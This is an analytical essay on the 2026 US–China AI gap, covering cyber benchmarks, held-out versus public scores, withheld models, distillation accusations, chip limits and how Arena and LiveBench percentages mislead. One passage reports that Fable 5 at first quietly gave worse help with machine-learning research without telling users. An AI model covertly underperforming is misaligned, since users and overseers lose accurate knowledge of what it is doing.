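Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the American score on ExploitBench as 76.2%, which is an average for models that the two institutes did not name. Without the models' release dates, the table can't be used to estimate how far behind Kimi K3 was in time. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report helps a little because it includes ExploitBench scores for two named models, GPT-5.5 (41%) and Opus 4.8 (38%). These scores suggest that Kimi K3 had not caught up with a model nearly three months older, although Artificial Analysis had rated Kimi K3 as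 comparable to both models for general use.

These comparisons are rough. CAISI's earlier report put GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9, and the joint report two weeks later put it at 24%. The published error bars evidently leave out some variation between test runs. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is also less certain than other models' ratings because it is based only on ExploitBench.

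Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, an occasional success that an average can hide. The two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. Even a one-in-ten success rate may matter to a defender, since an attacker can try again. But the simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies only to small, weakly protected systems.

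Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but other testers also found the model strong. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). When the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, the model completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). On Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models,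 according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

By the end of the year, an open-weight model had repeated the spring's jump. On 8 December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Mythos 5 dates from June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about four months later, in October, and made the weights available for anyone to download in November, a lag of about five months. UK AISI judged that the gap "has broadly held" since July.

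Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi completed the attack on one small network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. A difference of one success in ten attempts could easily be due to chance, so the results support parity between the two models but not a Chinese lead. Neither model got through the most difficult network, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed.

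Martin also quotes a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that open-weight models will probably reach the current closed frontier in 2027. The forecast fits the record so far. If the lag stays at four to seven months, open-weight models would reach the December frontier between the following April and July.

CAISI has not published a comparable update. In early December, NIST's site listed no CAISI model assessment later than the one on GLM-5.3, so neither government has yet tested whether the gap in general capability widened with the American models released in the autumn.

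### Public and held-out scores compared

CAISI tested the same models on a public software benchmark and a held-out one. SWE-Bench Verified, the public benchmark, tests whether a model can fix real problems in well-known software projects. PortBench is CAISI's own private test, in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language. The table combines results from the two 2026 reports.

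| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held-out) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 3 |
| Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% | 33 |

The two Chinese models seem to have been trained to do well on public tests. V4 was five points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 16 behind on the held-out PortBench. The contrast is larger across the whole suite. On the six public tests outside cybersecurity, V4 averaged 88% and Opus 4.6 87%. On the two held-out tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, V4 averaged 45% and Opus 4.6 nearly 62%.

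A large drop from a public test to a private one doesn't prove that a model was tuned to the public test, because the private test may be harder. It is therefore more useful to compare models with equal public scores. Suppose that two models both score 75% on a public coding test, and that on a private one the first scores 60% and the second 45%. The private test's difficulty could explain the first model's 15-point drop, but the second model's further 15 points need another explanation, and tuning to the public test is one possibility.

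GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, fits that description. Its public score is within two points of V4's and GLM-5.2's, and its held-out score is slightly lower than both. On this evidence, the Chinese models did as well on PortBench as expected from their public results. This is only one comparison, and OpenAI may have tuned its small model too, but if the drop proves tuning by the Chinese labs, it also proves tuning by OpenAI. The same ambiguity applies to Opus 4.8, which beat GPT-5.5 by six points on the public test and lost to it by 17 on the private one. Anthropic might have tuned its model to SWE-Bench Verified, or Opus might just be better at fixing programs than at translating them.

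More detailed data could separate these explanations. If a developer had trained a model on a benchmark's actual questions, the model would do about as well on the hard questions as on the easy ones, and its score would fall on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the developer had instead trained it on many similar problems, the model would have a real but narrow skill: it would also do well on the new questions, but not on different kinds of work. Over several releases, either kind of training would produce gains on public tests that hardly appear on private ones. We can't distinguish these cases from CAISI's published totals, and PortBench has appeared in only two of its reports.

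Even without tuning, a developer can report selectively by running many tests honestly and publishing only the ones on which its model does well. CAISI got the same result as DeepSeek on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, which suggests that they disagree about V4 mainly because they counted different tests.

Chinese models also do badly on some public tests. V4 scored an estimated 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, 14 points below Opus 4.6 and 39 below GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2 Thinking was far behind on Cybench and CVE-Bench. Most of these tests, like PortBench, require long work with tools, in which one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. The tests that show almost no gap are mostly exams on which every recent model scores above 90%, which leaves a leader little room to pull ahead. Some tuning may well have taken place, but the type and difficulty of the tasks explain at least as much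 of the pattern.

### Objections to the V4 report

The eight-month figure is the one people are most likely to repeat, but one argument against it is that nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench. When the V4 report came out, CAISI had promised a full description of the test but had not published one. Secrecy keeps a held-out test useful, but it also means outsiders must trust CAISI to have chosen fair tasks and scored them correctly. ARC-AGI-2 is less of a problem because a separate organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, maintains it. However, it was the only abstract-reasoning test in the results, and abstract reasoning made up a fifth of the estimate.

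The other seven tests are easier to check, because DeepSeek published V4's weights and anyone with enough computing power can run the model on those tests. On Epoch AI's scores, which come from a different and broader set of benchmarks, the best Chinese model was 6.6 months behind on 1 July. CAISI's estimate is longer, but changing the matching rule can shift an estimate by about as much as the two differ.

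CAISI's cost comparison leaves out most of DeepSeek's price advantage. It excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or that cost significantly more per token (the unit of text that developers charge for). Only GPT-5.4 mini remained. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. Many customers, however, would be choosing between V4 and a much more expensive American model. UK AISI compared V4 with one such model, Opus 4.5, which had performed similarly on its narrow cyber tests. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4 cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

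CAISI's comparison tests whether a buyer could get similar performance from an American company for the same money, which is a reasonable question. Mostly, a buyer could not, so CAISI probably didn't design the comparison to flatter American industry. The September 2025 result had favoured the American side, with one American model matching V3.1 at 35% lower cost. Neither cost comparison affects the estimate of the lag.

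The government's interest in the answer is harder to dismiss. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, and its duties include advancing American leadership in AI. When it released the first DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". This interest could bias the numbers in either direction, since a wide gap makes American companies look good and a narrow one strengthens the case for urgent action against China.

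CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing V4's results, which would have prevented it from dropping tests on which V4 did well. It could still have chosen subjects in which the United States was already known to lead, and the September evaluation had identified cybersecurity and software engineering as two of them. But CAISI did try to get good results from Chinese models. It ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings and used Z.ai's own prompt for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, where scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt.

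The best outside check comes from UK AISI, which answers to a different government. It put V4 five months behind on narrow cyber tasks and more than seven months behind on the simulated network. These results cover only one of CAISI's five subjects, but they suggest that CAISI's eight-month estimate is plausible, though towards the high end.

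## What release dates, withheld models, chips and distillation reveal

Most estimates of the gap date each model from its release, but labs have their models for some time before that. The gap between two labs is therefore the gap between their releases, plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower held back its own. If the leader waits three months and the follower waits two weeks, a measured lag of five months means the labs are seven and a half months apart.

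Outsiders seldom know either waiting time, but they know more than usual about Claude Mythos Preview, a withheld model (one that stays inside a lab or goes only to selected users).

### Mythos Preview's three dates

Anthropic says in the system card for Mythos Preview (the technical report on the model) that early signs in training pointed to very strong general capabilities. For the first time, it therefore spent 24 hours reviewing a model's alignment before letting staff use it widely, to make sure the model would not damage internal systems. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and opened it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing software. The first model of the same class that any customer could use, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June, according to Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), fifteen weeks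 after staff first had access to Mythos Preview.

A rival's lag depends on which of these dates you count from. In July, scaling01 projected when Chinese models would reach an ECI of 161, the estimated score of Mythos Preview. The table shows the number of months from each date to two of those projections.

| Count starts from | Any Chinese model reaches 161 (7 March 2027) | Moonshot reaches 161 (23 December 2026) |
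|---|---|---|
| Internal use, 24 February | 12.4 months | 9.9 months |
| Announcement, 7 April | 11.0 months | 8.5 months |
| General release of Fable 5, 9 June | 8.9 months | 6.5 months |

The choice of date changes the lag by about three and a half months, which is half of China's average lag since 2023. The February date is better for judging what Anthropic could do in its own research, and the June date for judging what customers could buy. scaling01 used the April date, partly because nobody knows when other labs' staff got their models. Counting Anthropic's model from internal use and Moonshot's from release would exaggerate the gap, since Moonshot's staff also had Kimi K3 before the public did.

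Withholding Mythos Preview hid a large American lead, but only briefly. In late February the model may have been almost four points ahead of every released model on the ECI, or more than three months of progress at the usual pace, since no model released before 5 March scored as high as 157.3. In April OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which Epoch AI later scored at 161.7. After that, comparing the two countries' released models missed little of America's general capability, although comparing Anthropic's released models with OpenAI's still understated Anthropic's capability. These figures are rough, because the 90% interval around Mythos Preview's estimated score runs from 158 to 166.

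Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Without human help, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic concluded that broad access could speed up attacks, so it first gave the model to a small number of partners for defensive work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, writes that Anthropic deemed the model too dangerous to release. But Anthropic also judged that catastrophic risks remained low, and it said its safety framework did not require it to withhold the model. The delay was therefore a choice, and another leader might not make it. Cost could have been a further reason, though Anthropic does not give it. scaling01 mentions a rumour that Mythos has ten trillion parameters, which would make it expensive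 to run.

General release did not give everyone the same model. AWS describes Mythos 5, which only a small group can use, as Fable 5 without its safety classifiers. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* recounts that Fable 5 at first gave users worse help with machine-learning research without telling them. After protests, Anthropic changed it to refuse such requests or pass them to a weaker model, and to tell the user. If Anthropic's own researchers do not face the same limits on machine-learning research, the company's advantage in building its next model is larger than tests of Fable 5 suggest.

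### Releasing without waiting

A developer that releases a model as soon as it works looks closer to the frontier than it is. thezvi gives the example of R1, which DeepSeek released as quickly as it could in January 2025. DeepSeek's paper on R1 listed problems that the company had not had time to fix, and an update in May fixed them. A more cautious lab with the same model might have waited for the May version and looked four months slower.

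Moonshot did not submit Kimi K3 for the White House's voluntary 30-day review. If it had, and had waited for the result, it would have released the same model on 15 August instead of 16 July, and the measured lag would have been a month longer. A month is also scaling01's guess for how much the extra testing at American labs adds to the gap. Checking that guess would require knowing when each lab finished training a model and how long it then spent on tests, which labs rarely publish.

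Labs also wait for reasons other than testing. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models because release rules were unclear, and presumed that GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 had already finished training. Both models came out later that year and raised the frontier, as scaling01's theory predicted, but that does not show they were ready in July.

### The distillation accusations

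How long labs wait to release their models affects how close a follower looks, but whether it can stay close depends on how it catches up. American officials and companies mostly cite distillation as the method. In its simplest form, a developer sends a stronger model many prompts, keeps the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's answers, then train the weaker model on those grades. Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use.

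Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic based these attributions on internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, matching observations by other companies. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It also detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

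Anthropic did not publish the underlying logs, but it can see its own traffic, and the details it gave are specific enough to be good evidence that the labs collected Claude's answers on a large scale. Anthropic also claimed that the labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, which the number of exchanges can't establish. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the exchanges and MiniMax for nearly 80%, yet DeepSeek had the best Chinese model on the ECI at the start of 2026. Anthropic may have missed some of DeepSeek's traffic, and a grade may be more useful to a lab than an ordinary answer, but the count alone is a poor measure of how much a lab gained. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these labs and uses the accusation to argue for export controls on chips.

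The White House took up the accusation in April, when its science director, Michael Kratsios, argued in a memo that models built by distillation rest on "fragile foundations" and might become less reliable as American defences improved (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In a July social-media post about Kimi K3, he claimed that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 and had used restricted Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

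The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation on 8 September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the "critical core" of the companies' development. They also alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless", according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

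The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and R1 had come out that January. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3, or they may have merged evidence from different periods. The error makes the list a poor guide to which American models helped train which DeepSeek models, though it does not show that the distillation campaign never happened.

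Dates also limit what Fable 5 could have contributed to Kimi K3. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 just over five weeks (37 days) after Fable 5's release, and thezvi reports that Kimi K3's training data ended in early 2026. Fable 5 was not yet public then, so its answers could hardly have been part of the initial large-scale training. They could have helped in the later refinement, when a developer teaches a model to follow instructions, write code and use tools. That would fit Greenblatt's estimate that Kimi K3 was further behind in its initial training than in its refinement.

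### Replies to the accusations

Nathan Lambert gives the fullest reply in *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* (2026). Lambert, who has built open models, accepts that Moonshot may have distilled closed American models but thinks this contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". He believes Moonshot is solving the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic by improving its data, algorithms and training tools. His evidence is Moonshot's published technical work and his own visits to Chinese labs. This shows that Moonshot has engineering skill, but a skilled lab could also have distilled heavily.

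Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, also doubts that distillation can explain Kimi K3's performance. thezvi quotes him as judging the model about level with the best public models of early 2026 on long coding tasks. Ball's opinion carries some extra weight because his employer would benefit from the opposite conclusion, though it rests on what he calls fairly limited use. thezvi thinks distillation clearly contributed to K3's performance but falls far short of fully explaining it.

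These views are closer than they sound, because almost nobody in the American debate denies that Chinese labs distil, and the agencies do not claim that distillation is all they do. The two sides disagree about how much worse, or how much later, Kimi K3 would have been without distillation, and neither has given a number.

### Measuring the contribution of distillation

The clearest test would be to train the same model twice with the same computing power, once on the answers from American models and once on a similar amount of other data, and compare the results. Only Moonshot could do this for Kimi K3. Other researchers could run a smaller test by fine-tuning an open-weight model both ways, although the benefit might differ for a model with trillions of parameters.

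The pattern of a model's abilities offers some clues about whether it was distilled from another model. One commentator quoted by thezvi suggested that Kimi K3 might be weak at hacking because it had learned from Fable 5, which refuses hacking tasks. The government tests did find that Kimi K3 was well behind at hacking, but a developer that left hacking out of its training data would get the same result. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, matched Mythos 5 on UK AISI's simulated networks, although only selected users had access to Mythos 5. Either Moonshot got around the filters on the public models, or it developed much of that ability itself, or the ability came with general improvements in coding.

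scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation by looking for a sudden acceleration. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese labs began improving faster than American ones between August and October 2025. That is many months after late 2024, when the agencies say distillation began, and scaling01 does not consider it a good estimate. The acceleration could also have come from labs training for the skills on that index, or from luck. Selection is another possibility, because scaling01 looked at the two fastest-improving Chinese labs.

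If distillation matters greatly, labs should slow down when American companies block it, so cutting off access would be a more direct test. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. An unnamed person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. This is the best evidence so far that a large Chinese model needed American outputs to stay on schedule, but it comes from one anonymous source and concerns one delay.

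Access to chips tightened at the same time, which complicates the test. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers facing both restrictions. If their progress slows in 2027, separating the two effects will require details of individual projects, such as whether a lab had enough computing power but lacked training data.

### Efficiency and model size

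Chinese labs may also be getting more out of each chip. Language models use a calculation called attention to relate each piece of a text to the others. In its standard form, doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work. The chip analyst Brendan Burke, quoted by Osmonbekov, says that limited computing power forced Chinese labs to look for more efficient algorithms, and that they found some that reduce this work about tenfold.

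Kimi K3 uses one such method. It also divides its network into 896 parts, called experts, and activates only 16 at a time, so each word needs a small fraction of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot estimates that, with these and other changes, Kimi K3 gets as much capability from a given amount of computing as Kimi K2 would from about 2.5 times as much. But the figure is Moonshot's own, and it compares only Moonshot's models. To know whether efficiency narrowed the gap, we would also need to know how much efficiency improved at OpenAI and Anthropic over the same period, which they do not publish. A better comparison would estimate how much computing each lab needed to reach the same score on held-out tests.

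Lambert adds that Chinese labs have raised far less money than American ones and have had fewer customers, which leaves a larger share of their chips free for training. They lose some of this advantage as their models become popular. After Kimi K3 came out, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it could not meet demand.

Some of Kimi K3's improvement came from size. It is almost twice as large as DeepSeek V4, and scaling01 infers from a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor that Claude Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion parameters. On that estimate, Kimi K3 needed nearly twice as many parameters to compete with Opus. thezvi thinks Kimi K3 is about as good as expected for a Kimi model of its size, and notes that its preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. Epoch AI's later score was 1.8 points higher, so the model may be slightly above the trend.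 American labs rarely disclose their models' sizes, so this explanation is hard to test. If it is right, Moonshot probably can't repeat the jump easily, because doubling the size again would require many more chips.

### Chips and Moonshot's release interval

Moonshot seems to have struggled to find enough chips for Kimi K3. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* describes a report that suppliers did not have enough Blackwell chips in one place, so Moonshot linked eight-chip servers across several data centres. Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage* reports that Moonshot combined capacity from several cloud providers and wanted more Nvidia chips for its next model. In July, the US Commerce Department was formally investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms were using advanced American chips, according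 to The Information's *Nvidia Shares Are Priced For Everything To Go Wrong*. The investigation does not establish that Moonshot broke the rules, and Kratsios said only that the chips in Thailand were "likely" for training.

Chinese companies can also use domestic chips. Fortune (2026) reports that the internet company Meituan trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on them. That shows a Chinese company can train a very large model on domestic chips, but not that it can do so as quickly or as well as with foreign chips. According to Jiang's *Tech war*, the chairman of iFlytek, a voice-recognition company, said that domestic chips added three months to his company's development time. A researcher quoted by Tom's Hardware said Chinese chips were one or two generations behind Nvidia's and thought that training frontier models on them was difficult or impossible.

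The Business Times also reports, again from unnamed sources, that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects the interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. A US rule from November restricts that access. Moonshot could benefit from exaggerating the harm to get the rule relaxed, or from playing it down to reassure investors.

Suppose Moonshot is five months behind on the day it releases each major model. With six months between releases, its lag grows to eleven months before the next one and averages eight. With a year between releases, the lag grows to seventeen months and averages eleven. The longer gap between releases therefore adds three months to the average lag, even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last.

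The effect would be much larger if each release brought only the usual improvement. Suppose that a new Moonshot model typically gains as much as the frontier gains in six months. If it now takes a year to arrive, Moonshot falls another six months behind with each release, to eleven months at the next one and seventeen at the one after. Smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would soften this, and another Chinese lab might take the lead, though the chip rule also affects Moonshot's domestic rivals and could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months, which is well within the range of these examples.

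### What each cause implies for the gap

Distillation can keep a follower close to the leader without letting it overtake. The follower must wait until the leader's model is available, collect its answers and train on them, and by then the leader may have something better. Withholding a model makes the wait longer. Nobody outside Anthropic could learn from Mythos Preview in February, and the general public could not use a model of its class until 9 June. A rival that relied on public access and copied Fable 5 perfectly that day would still have been fifteen weeks behind Anthropic's staff. If the leader stopped improving, such a follower would catch up but then have no better answers to copy.

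Lambert points out that a student model can outperform its teacher. A developer can combine the strengths of several American models and use a stronger model to grade attempts at problems that the stronger model could not solve. Distillation could therefore put a follower ahead at particular tasks, but the follower would also need its own computing power and discoveries to take a broad lead.

Better methods could provide that lead, but they spread to other labs. Lambert traces Kimi K3's form of attention to academic work from late 2024, and Alibaba and Nvidia have since used related designs. When a Chinese lab publishes a method, American labs can apply it with many more chips. So a follower gains lasting ground only from methods the leader can't copy or has no use for.

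Catching up is also cheaper than leading, because the leader has already shown which ideas work. That advantage shrinks as the follower approaches the frontier, where it must pay for its own failed experiments. A lab can therefore close most of a gap quickly and then stall a few months behind, in which case a forecast that extends its recent progress will wrongly predict that it overtakes the leader.

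## How leaderboards, headlines and markets change the perceived lead

By Epoch AI's scores, China was about six or seven months behind the United States for most of the first nine months of 2026. News reports that year put the American lead at 2.7% in April, 6% in July and 3% in October. Axios also declared in July that the lead was gone. Nearly all of these claims came from two public leaderboards, Arena and LiveBench, whose scores appear quickly and are easy to quote.

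### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena, formerly LMArena, is a website where anyone can type a prompt and get answers from two unnamed models. The user votes for the better answer, and only then does the site reveal the names. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the company turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a close relative of the Elo system used in chess. On the chess scale, the formula is:

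chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points gives the higher-rated model a 64% chance, and a lead of 400 gives it 91%. As on the ECI, the ratings come from fitting all the results together, so two models can be compared even if they were never matched directly.

Only differences between ratings affect the predictions. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* calls Arena's scores "invariant to shifts", and the company set their level by fixing an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114. Arena also multiplies its results by 400 and adds 1,000 to make them look like chess ratings. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call this step "purely cosmetic" in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*.

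Users may vote for an answer because of its style or length even when it is less accurate. Many prompts are also too easy to reveal differences between strong models. In November 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), only 5.5% of prompts counted as expert-level. Suppose one model wins 90% of the votes against another on expert prompts, and the two split the votes evenly on all other prompts. The stronger model would win 52% of all votes, which gives it a lead of 15 rating points, compared with about 380 on the expert prompts alone.

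New ratings are also imprecise. Arena lists a model once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes. In a copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, a model with 5,121 votes has a margin of 8 points either way. With 1,000 votes, the margin would be about 18 points. Arena now shows the best and worst rank each model could plausibly hold, but headlines usually give a single rank.

Developers can also test several unreleased versions of a model on Arena and then choose which to publish. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, criticise this practice because it lets a developer pick a lucky result. If a lab tested five equally good versions with 1,000 votes each, the highest score would on average be about 11 points too high. Arena now marks such a score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model, according to its *Live and Community-Driven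 LLM Evaluation* (2026). Those votes should eventually correct the score, though probably after the launch-day articles have come out.

Singh and colleagues also found that developers of closed models got more Arena data than developers of open ones, which let them tune their models to the site. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this bias could have made the American lead look larger than it was.

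### The 2.7% gap

The most widely quoted figure of 2026 is the 2.7% gap between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. It comes from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI). In March 2026, Claude had an Arena rating of 1,503 and Dola-Seed had 1,464. With a 39-point lead, Claude would win about 56% of votes between them, counting a tie as half a win. Stanford HAI divided 39 by 1,464 to get 2.7% and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed".

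The percentage is arbitrary because the 1,464 depends on where Arena set the zero. If Arena had fixed Mixtral at 2,114 instead of 1,114, every rating would be 1,000 points higher and the same 39-point gap would be 1.6%. With Mixtral at 114, the gap would be 8.4%. Claude would still win 56% of the votes. The level also varies in practice. The sample results in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a guide to its ranking software, rate the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1,098, whereas the public leaderboard had it at 1,440.

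Here are the other Arena gaps that Stanford HAI reports, with the chance of winning a vote worked out from the formula.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Gap as reported | Leader's chance of winning a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed over open-weight, May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| Closed over open-weight, August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
| US over China, February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| US over China, March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
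| Closed over open-weight, March 2026 | 49 | 3.3% or 3.4% | 57% |

The last gap has two percentages because Stanford HAI gives one in its summary and the other in the main text. Dividing 49 by the leader's rating gives 3.3%, and dividing by the follower's gives 3.4%.

The 39-point gap is roughly five months of progress, since the best American rating rose about 7.5 points a month between February 2025 (1,405) and March 2026 (1,503). This estimate is rough because ratings also drift as users and opponents change, but it is much closer to Epoch AI's lag than to zero.

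The table also shows that the American lead over China grew from 5 points to 39 in the year before the report. Few readers of the coverage would have guessed this. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) was fairly restrained, while Rogelberg's *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (2026) used stronger words for the same finding. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) described the gap as "2.7% and shrinking" and set it beside gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points from May 2023. Those earlier gaps were differences in test scores on other benchmarks, so subtracting 2.7% from them doesn't give a meaningful result.

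### Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages

Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial-data company's research arm, produced a second series. It put the gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. On 5 October, it reported a new low of about 3%, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash.

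The October figure comes from LiveBench, which scores models from 0 to 100 on questions and puzzles. 凤凰网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) gives DeepSeek's score as 81.1 and the best Anthropic score as 83.4. The 2.3-point gap rounds to 2.8% of either score, so Bloomberg Intelligence seems to have divided the gap by one of them. The coverage does not explain the formula or give the scores behind the May and June figures.

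A percentage gap makes more sense on LiveBench than on Arena because a LiveBench score of zero means getting nothing right. The size of the gap still depends on whether you compare points gained or points lost. Anthropic's model lost 16.6 points and DeepSeek's lost 18.9, so DeepSeek's model gained 3% fewer points and lost 14% more. Near the top of a test, comparing points lost is often more informative, since all strong models get the easy questions right.

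The choice of test mattered even more. Three weeks later, on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 32 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. V4.1 Flash was therefore 3% behind the leader on one leaderboard and 45% behind on another in the same month. Another Chinese model scored higher than V4.1 Flash on the second.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% and Stanford's 2.7% in the same article. When all these figures are put in date order, switching leaderboards makes the American lead appear to triple, from 2.7% in March to 9% in May. It then appears to fall to 6% in June and 3% by October. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst, warned that such rankings change, and he was mainly interested in whether Chinese companies would gain market share.

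### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. OpenAI had announced o1, the first prominent reasoning model, only four months earlier, and R1 appeared to do much the same for far less money. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, written during the excitement, lists what impressed people. DeepSeek reportedly had only 100 to 150 engineers. Training V3, the model R1 was built on, reportedly cost $5.5 million. Users could get R1 for about a thirtieth of o1's price, or download it and run it themselves.

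Many people concluded that China had caught up, and some investors concluded that AI would need far fewer expensive chips. On 27 January, a week after the release, technology shares fell sharply and Nvidia lost 17% of its value. According to Stanford HAI, major US technology companies temporarily lost more than a trillion dollars in value.

The cost comparison was misleading because it set the $5.5 million spent training one model against the entire budgets of American labs. DeepSeek also had an easier job because it was following other labs. Second Thoughts quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that training models to reason was still at an early, cheap stage and that several companies could briefly produce similar models.

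R1 also made a stronger first impression than its abilities justified. DeepSeek offered it in a free app that displayed the model's full reasoning, whereas OpenAI hid o1's. People found the reasoning fascinating and liked R1's less corporate style. But early testers mostly judged R1 less capable than o1, and OpenAI had already shown results from o1's successor, o3. OpenAI released a smaller version, o3-mini, on 31 January. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, thinks that within two weeks of R1's release it was very clear that American labs were still ahead.

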